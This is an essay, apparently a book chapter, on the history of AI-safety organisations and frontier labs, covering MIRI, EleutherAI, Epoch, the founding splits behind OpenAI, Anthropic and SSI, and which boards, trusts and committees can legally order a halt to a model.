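In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained why MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research. The leadership had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and had been surprised by how reasonably the public reacted to warnings. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon admitted that the new plan was very unlikely to work but said every other plan looked worse. That May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

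Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She thought that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that over the next one to three years, technical evidence aimed at laboratories and government advisers would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation. MIRI went ahead with the new strategy but kept a small amount of alignment research. Some researchers left and had trouble finding a new base. According to a commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a network set up for several of them applied for a grant and got relatively little.

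Donations from 2020 and 2021 were large enough that MIRI held no fundraiser for six years, according to MIRI (2025), so it could change its purpose before finding out whether donors supported the new one. When it held a fundraiser in December 2025, it raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Altogether, the money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

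### EleutherAI and Conjecture

A MIRI researcher also played a part in EleutherAI's history, a year before the group existed. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student, tried to reproduce the full version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. Google gave him free computing time, and he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He planned to publish the copy on July 1, which CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* calls deliberate defiance of OpenAI. But first he wrote 11,000 words defending the plan and invited people to change his mind.

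The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* describes what happened next. Three OpenAI staff talked with Leahy for an hour, and he found them friendly and informative but still planned to go ahead with the release. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would someday build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Leahy kept most of his original opinions about GPT-2 but decided not to release the model.

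Leahy was giving up less than he had thought, because his copy of OpenAI's model turned out to be weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already published. One commenter suspected that this embarrassment and the flattering attention from important people influenced his decision more than the argument did. The post's author replied that the flattering hour with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's mind. That is a fair answer, though Leahy himself agreed that the gesture was symbolic.

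In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a server on the chat service Discord, for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and publish it. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defended this apparent reversal. It argued that safety researchers needed to look inside large models, which few could afford to train, and that models the size of GPT-3 would not end the world, since GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. It also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed a method so simple that any well-funded group could follow it if volunteers with donated computers could.

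EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. It suggested a limit of a quadrillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The rest of its case for release depends on present models being fairly safe and easy to copy. It barely addresses the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, that researchers should build a habit of restraint while the models were still harmless.

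The group released a series of models, and in early 2022 its GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model. That year Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, a London alignment company, with Gabriel Alfour. Conjecture wrote rules sorting its projects into public, private and secret, a policy closer to MIRI's from 2018 than to EleutherAI's. Leahy became a prominent campaigner against the race to AGI, and in 2024 he and Alfour co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument that the race threatens everyone. Gao went to OpenAI to work on alignment.

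EleutherAI continued without them. It became a nonprofit in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, according to EleutherAI. As other organizations made large models available, it shifted toward studying such models. Its Pythia models, for example, come with snapshots from throughout training and a record of the order of the training data, so researchers can trace how a model learned something.

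### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, tracks how much compute developers use and how quickly models improve. Philanthropists worried about AI risk paid for much of its work. In April 2025 one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work. It would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practice computer-based jobs. Mechanize's founders pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and Besiroglu said that full automation would bring vast abundance and much higher living standards.

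Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took the news as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been helping frontier development. Epoch was already sensitive to this charge. It had built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. In January 2025 Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement. Epoch stayed separate from Mechanize and continued its research.

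In November, the founders replied to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer, so they answered Yudkowsky and Soares's as the nearest thing to one. Goertzel had made almost the same complaint in 2010, but it was weaker by 2025 because Yudkowsky and Soares had written a book setting out their case. A better question is whether any observation could prove that case wrong, which the reply's title denies.

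Mechanize found customers among the companies at the frontier. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was already working with Anthropic.

### Why it was cheap to reverse or leave

Yudkowsky had little to give up in 2002 except a programming language and his reputation as someone who would soon write code. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 cost him less than a laptop, while OpenAI was already hoping in 2017 to spend up to $12 million on chips. Nobody at the Institute or EleutherAI held shares that would lose value if their group stopped.

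The people who left could also take most of what they needed. Goertzel kept working on OpenCog because the code was open, and EleutherAI's models remained available to everyone after Leahy and Black left. Mechanize's founders needed investors, but they could use what they had learned at Epoch without its permission.

Leaving was easy, which may have made it less necessary to settle disagreements. The Institute and Goertzel could each pursue their own plan, so neither had to win the argument. Leahy's decision in 2019 is the best example here of an opponent changing somebody's mind, but it concerned a model that hardly worked. It is weak evidence of how a company would respond to the same argument with billions of dollars at stake.

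### Whether cautious research helped the builders

Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious interest in crediting a fierce critic with this influence. But the Institute did spend years telling talented people that smarter-than-human AI was possible and enormously important, and some of them concluded that they should build it.

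EleutherAI's effect is easier to estimate because it published code, data and models that others could use. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months, and Meta would have finished its own large model about two weeks sooner. These are one forecaster's guesses, but the difference makes sense because Meta had more and better-trained engineers. If the estimates are roughly right, EleutherAI's openness probably did little for the leading companies and more for small groups.

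Small groups include builders as well as safety researchers. EleutherAI says that its community started or contributed to other projects, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times. The group was also founded partly to speed up research. Stella Biderman, who leads it, told the US Senate that its founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had "stifled innovation" and research on the model's limitations and biases.

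The builders gained three experienced researchers when Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch. Companies could have used Epoch's charts whether or not anyone left, because the charts were public. But the three had also spent years studying what makes AI improve, partly with money from donors who feared the result, and no publication policy could have stopped them from taking that knowledge with them.

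## Leaving to found a more cautious laboratory

The people who left EleutherAI and Epoch needed little more than their knowledge to start again. People who leave a leading company to build frontier models elsewhere also need thousands of chips and someone to pay for them. Three laboratories have nonetheless started with a promise to be more careful than an existing one: OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. OpenAI fits this pattern least, because most of its founders had never worked for Google, the company they were worried about, though Sutskever did leave it to join.

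### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

In May 2015, before he had a laboratory to defend, Altman made the race argument in its simplest form in an email to Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that the parties to Musk's lawsuit made public.

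Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. A nonprofit would own the technology on the world's behalf. Altman suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern it and decide how to use the technology for good when the answer wasn't obvious. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict between safety and money.

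Musk replied "Agree on all", but by November he thought paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He later sued OpenAI, after it had set up a for-profit arm.

Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Donors eventually gave only about $135 million, and OpenAI was looking to companies for help within a year. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million and OpenAI would advise Microsoft on its cloud offerings.

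OpenAI's founders were in a hurry from the start. As they prepared to announce the lab in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The founders raised salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and that this was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that OpenAI was serious.

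Sutskever was calmer. He answered that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. Large clusters of machines helped, he said, but mattered less than ideas. By mid-2017 he thought big experiments mattered most. So the founders committed to beating Google before they knew how much it would cost.

OpenAI's founders had a theory of safety that was mostly about who would hold the technology. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker, saying that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. An outsider had already warned Musk in January that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever considered the case critics feared, in which AI suddenly improves itself and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one. Open publication would then help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware, so he expected OpenAI to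 share less as it got closer to building AI. No one in these emails proposes building more slowly than DeepMind.

### Musk's exit

Musk had worried that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", according to emails that Transformer covered, and that fear was his reason for starting OpenAI. When the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever raised the same concern about Musk. They objected that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

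Musk left the board in February 2018, after failing to get his way from inside. He didn't think OpenAI could keep up with modest funding. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email that OpenAI later released in a post (Fortune, 2024). In the same post, OpenAI's leaders complained that he had told them they would fail, started a competitor, and sued them once they made progress.

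That competitor was xAI. Musk had left OpenAI because he couldn't control it, and he founded xAI five years later. In court in April 2026, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means using their outputs to train its own model, Grok. Musk called this general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, answered "Partly".

### How the Anthropic founders came to leave

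The most detailed account of Anthropic's origins is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. They interviewed current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI and people close to the leaders. Most of the account therefore relies on the memories of people who may have sides to defend, although it also draws on an email and a memo from the time.

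The disagreement began in 2016 in a San Francisco group house, where Dario Amodei lived with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that took AI risk seriously early on. Greg Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Dario wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they didn't want to inform the public, and later saw the conversation as an early sign of how OpenAI and Anthropic would differ. This is a little odd in hindsight, since Dario became one of the most outspoken public figures on AI's effects.

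Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of each employee's contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. One of the dismissed employees later co-founded Anthropic.

That autumn an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with each other and with the American government. Brockman saw a way to raise money from this by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

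Amodei stayed at OpenAI after Musk left because Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. But Altman had also told the two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. When Amodei learned this, he felt that the promises conflicted.

The next fight was over the work that became GPT. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the lab's language models, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Amodei, then research director, refused to let him. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept him. When Amodei listed his reasons at a staff meeting, he mortified Radford by saying that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

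Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that it was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had invited him to. He also complained when Brockman, who had contributed less to OpenAI's charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make Amodei vice president of research and told the board that he would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

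A few months later Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said that an executive told him, and the siblings shouted at him. In March 2020, after Altman asked the executives to review one another, Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted him point by point.

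By late 2020 a group around Dario was preparing to leave, and Daniela ran the negotiations. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. The Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees left soon afterwards.

Until then, Amodei had won many of his disputes and had plenty of what Hirschman called voice. He had kept Brockman away from the language models and gained a promotion, and his team had trained GPT-3 on a scale that many colleagues thought absurd. But each win depended on an arrangement with Altman, and by 2020 Amodei no longer trusted them.

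### Competing explanations for the split

The usual explanation for the split is that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, a short commentary on the investigation, finds plenty of support in it for this explanation but adds personal slights and power struggles. The clearest disagreement about safety itself was over selling AGI to rival governments.

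According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 as fast as possible, using all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft, at a time when a model that took a few dozen was considered large. Some colleagues proposed scaling up more gradually, but he overruled them with the support of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He did want to wait, at least for a while, before releasing the model. It would therefore be misleading to say that he left OpenAI because it was building too fast.

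In May 2021 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the split, traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that there had been many questions about how to do the deal, but that the deal wasn't why the group left. He also denied that they objected to commercialization, pointing out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself.

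Hao's account complicates the Microsoft explanation, because the future Anthropic founders' own work helped secure the investment. Bill Gates had been unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing and robotics projects, but an enlarged version of GPT-2 won him over just enough for the deal to proceed. Amodei's team then used Microsoft's machines for GPT-3.

A memo from his last weeks at OpenAI still suggests that commerce mattered to him. According to To Vima, he divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies, among which he counted OpenAI, expected to improve the world by selling useful products and eventually AGI. A "public good" company would do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. This shows that he disagreed with OpenAI about how much commerce there should be, but it doesn't contradict his later denial,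 since his ideal company would still sell things.

Distrust of the leaders explains the timing of the departure better than Microsoft's investment or the argument about selling AGI. Microsoft had invested well over a year before the group left, and the argument was three years old, while the quarrel in the conference room and the hostile reviews were recent. Amodei said in the Fridman interview that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people you trust. Altman's honesty was questioned again when the board dismissed him in 2023, but an internal investigation later cleared him, as The Decoder points out.

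It is harder to say how much the struggle over credit and control mattered. Amodei's final conditions concerned his place in the organization and a colleague he disliked, and published accounts mention no demand about when OpenAI should train or release a model. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic has good reason to care who directs it, and the same demand can serve both safety and ambition, so these conditions don't prove that safety was a pretext. Being left out of a meeting with Obama, however, seems to have had little to do with safety.

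### From research laboratory to listed company

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and it later added a trust that elects most of its board. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Much of the 2022 money came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Although large for a company doing research, these sums were small for one that wanted to keep training frontier models.

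Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 but chose not to release it. In March 2023 it began selling access to Claude, and that September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. From then on Anthropic had customers who expected better models and a large backer whose cloud business could sell them. The founders had argued for studying frontier models, which always meant that someone would have to pay for them. Anthropic chose to fund them by competing with OpenAI for the same customers.

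By 2026 the two companies were also competing for investors. As recently as May, many advisers expected OpenAI to take the first steps toward a stock-market listing, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It sold the shares at $83 each, and at the day's peak of $114.99 the company was worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed just above $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, making the company worth roughly $1.7 trillion. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’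 AI appetite’*. The other 90% would still lose value if Anthropic fell behind.

Anthropic's quarrel with OpenAI has become part of its marketing. People inside the company describe its brand as the "healthy alternative", and Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell something harmful. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran advertising that criticized OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot, without naming OpenAI. This marketing gives Anthropic a commercial reason to be careful, or at least to look careful to people who can't inspect its models.

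Anthropic has sometimes lost business over a principle. In early 2026 it fought with the Pentagon over the military use of AI, and the Trump administration barred it from doing business there. Anthropic sued. Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work for the Pentagon, and Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff. The dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay training a new one.

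### Whether the founders sped up the race

Critics argue that Anthropic's founders did more to start the race than to slow it. Several of them worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and published papers explaining the work. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, later co-founded Anthropic. EleutherAI's founders blamed that paper for most of the damage.

Amodei and his colleagues gave several reasons for building these models at the time. They expected someone else to do it soon anyway. If OpenAI built one first, they thought, it would have time to make the model safe before a less careful rival released one. They also needed better language models for their safety research. In 2017 some of them had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values.

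The claim that someone else would have done it soon is the most doubtful. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on, but Google hadn't trained a model like GPT-3. Even after GPT-3 appeared, Google's leaders turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool the company's compute for one giant model. Meta's researchers also asked for resources and didn't get them. Hao concludes that other companies and investors put unlimited sums into scaling only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

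This evidence helps the founders in one respect, since they had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT. Altman and the staff who stayed made the decision that set off the spending. But without GPT-3 there might have been no ChatGPT to release, and some critics guess that the group's work brought such a product forward by several years, though nobody can test that. Dean's proposal suggests that Google might have built one eventually, so it seems more likely that the founders made the race start earlier than that they caused a race that would never otherwise have happened.

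The plan to use a lead for safety also depended on keeping the lead, and publishing the method made that harder. Anthropic later became more guarded about research that makes models more capable. Its founders could reasonably say they had learned from the experience, but they had also benefited from it, because they left OpenAI knowing how to train a frontier model when very few people did.

Founding Anthropic added another competitor. Amodei responds that a careful leader can create a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its practices. This argument defends having a careful leader, but many people heard a different promise in 2021. They had reason to expect a laboratory that would hold back, and five years later it was raising more money than any company in history to keep building.

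### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, regretted it within days, and left OpenAI the following May. In June 2024 he founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. He seemed determined to avoid the pressures that had changed OpenAI. SSI's first product would be a safe superintelligence, and it would "not do anything else up until then". It would develop safety and capability together and "scale in peace", without the distraction of product launches.

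Investors were willing to fund this with no near-term prospect of revenue. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion, when it had around 20 employees. It published no research for two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Its website offered little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

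SSI had no products, but competitors still wanted its people. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July, and Sutskever took over his job.

Sutskever's plan was also changing. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research", because adding more data and compute would no longer bring the leaps of previous years. He still saw advantages in staying out of the market, but he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and early, partly because people struggle to imagine a very powerful system until they can see one. He said SSI would release superintelligence in steps even if it aimed directly for it, and might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time. OpenAI had made a similar case for gradual release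 in 2023, when Sutskever was its chief scientist.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment in the company, reportedly $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within a year because, it said, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Nvidia profits when laboratories buy more chips, so SSI now has a shareholder with an interest in scaling, even if nobody at Nvidia is asking for a product.

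A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and reported that its first model might be close. Much of the excitement about it came from investors. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in SSI, said he had tried a model that would be the year's most important release, but didn't name it. Another investor, Gavin Baker, had said that SSI planned to release its first model in August. SSI doesn't seem to have released one by early December.

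Like MIRI under its policy of secrecy, SSI stays silent and so avoids handing its methods to rivals, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made any progress on safety. Sutskever also hasn't fully cut his ties to OpenAI. In the 2026 trial, he confirmed that he held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, roughly as much as his estimated stake in SSI.

### The three laboratories compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SSI |
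|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2015 | 2021 | June 2024 |
| First commercial model | GPT-3, June 2020 | Claude, March 2023 | Apparently none by December 2026 |
| Time taken | 4½ years | About 2 years | 2½ years so far |
| Money raised | About $135 million in early donations, then $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and much more since | $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing alone | About $7 billion |
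| Founding commitments kept | A nonprofit still owns part of the company | A legal duty to weigh a public purpose | No products before superintelligence, so far |
| Founding commitments dropped or loosened | Freedom from any need to make money; open research | The emphasis on research over selling products | The plan to release nothing before superintelligence, which Sutskever now says could change |

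Anthropic was the quickest to sell a model because its founders had already built GPT-3 at OpenAI, which had spent years on games and robots before it settled on language. Leaving is an awkward way to slow development because the staff whose objections carry the most weight are often those who know how to build the system, and they take that knowledge to the new company.

Sutskever had at least as much experience, so SSI's slower start shows that founders can choose not to sell early, but not that they are building slowly. A company can train models for years without releasing any, and SSI's plan to multiply its compute by ten would be ambitious for a laboratory with products. Disappointing sales have also never tested its investors' patience. OpenAI's donors and Anthropic's early backers were patient too, when the sums were much smaller.

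## Who could legally order a halt: owners, boards and trusts

Patient investors help a cautious founder, but they can lose patience. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore all tried to give someone other than the investors the power to order a halt. That power matters most when investors and most of the staff want to go ahead.

In late 2026, the three chains of command look roughly like this:

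| | Who chooses the directors | Who can stop a model | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's parent company, Alphabet, where co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | DeepMind's and Google's executives, under Alphabet's board | Alphabet |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The chief executive or the Foundation's safety committee | Mostly the Foundation, after warning the attorneys general |
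| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can decide the other three | The executives, under the board | Several groups acting together, apparently including the founders and employees |

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised the founders that it wouldn't put their technology to military use and that an ethics board would oversee it. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a sister magazine of *The Economist*, that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board, rather than Google, control of any AGI that DeepMind built. But the companies never said who sat on the board, and it met only once, in 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters. Elon Musk took part in that meeting and co-founded OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, a few months later.

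After Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, the founders sought a firmer arrangement and proposed turning DeepMind into what they called a global interest company. Suleyman described the plan in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. DeepMind would become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that many charities use. An independent board of trustees would sit alongside the directors who ran the business. Alphabet would remain the main funder and get an exclusive licence to the technology, while DeepMind would spend much of its profit on public purposes such as health care and clean energy.

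The talks lasted for years. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* the following month. According to Olson's sources, the founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Instead, DeepMind got another ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives.

Google has said little in public about why it refused. Suleyman concluded that the plan had asked too much of the company, and the finances may explain why. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Under the founders' plan, Alphabet would have kept funding the work while giving up ownership and the right to choose who was in charge. The founders also wanted independent trustees, largely so that they could hold back the most powerful systems, and that power would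 have made the licence worth less.

No one at DeepMind has the legal power to delay work against Google's wishes. Hassabis has plenty of informal influence, especially since 2023, when Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined group. But in a serious dispute he would have to persuade his superiors or threaten to resign.

### OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a veto

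OpenAI started out with much of what DeepMind's founders wanted. The 2015 nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors, so the board could have stopped a project without asking any investor. The board also controlled the capped-profit company that OpenAI added in 2019. That company's first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later conversion.

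OpenAI's directors could legally overrule both Microsoft and the staff. But when they dismissed Altman in 2023, staff and investors forced them to back down within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would take away most of its nonprofit's power to order a halt. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could both object. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. That month OpenAI (2025) also wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to rebut a petition against the restructuring, and insisted that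 it was meeting its legal obligations.

The conversion went through in October 2025. Neither attorney general objected, but they set conditions, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most important for anyone who wants to stop a model are these:

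- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
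- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, or to the loss of its right to appoint directors.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The committee can overrule that decision, which is the clearest power to stop a model at any of the three laboratories. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. Its remit covers the safety of both development and deployment, but the published terms mention a halt only for releases. A board resolution from September 2024 defines its powers more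 fully, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

The people who hold the veto may also be reluctant to use it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director at the time of the conversion who didn't also sit on the company's board. The others had to both protect the mission and oversee the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who observes the company's board without a vote. He is an alignment researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

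The Foundation has a financial interest in the company. It received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft got roughly 27% and employees and other investors got the rest. Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026. The Foundation will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this could make it favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

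Investors can also push back directly by voting to dismiss company directors. This takes two-thirds of the shareholder votes, and they can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, dismissal would need about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements. The threat is therefore fairly weak against a determined Foundation, but a director who hopes to keep the job may take it seriously.

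Changing the rules would be slow and visible, but possible. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the special shares that let the Foundation appoint directors. The 21 days give California time to go to court, but the memorandum requires the state's consent only for ending the memorandum itself. In its charter, which the company had to adopt, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain doesn't consider that promise legally binding on the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

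On paper, those at OpenAI who favored waiting could block a release that investors and nearly all the staff wanted, but they would need a majority of a small committee. At the time of the conversion, most of its members were also responsible for the company's business.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried from outside to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He sued in a California court in February 2024 and filed a new case in federal court that August. California's attorney general declined to join him. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that Altman lose his seat on its board. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the sum at stake at $150 billion.

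On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

A verdict for Musk might not have halted anything either. The case took more than two years to reach a jury, and OpenAI kept releasing models throughout. The judge also excluded the question of whether AI might cause human extinction. Someone inside OpenAI who wanted to stop a model would probably do better to take evidence to the attorneys general, who could in principle intervene if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

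### Anthropic's trust and its founders

No nonprofit controls Anthropic. Its directors have broad discretion to weigh profit against its public purpose, and under Delaware law only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue them for failing to balance the two properly. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions.

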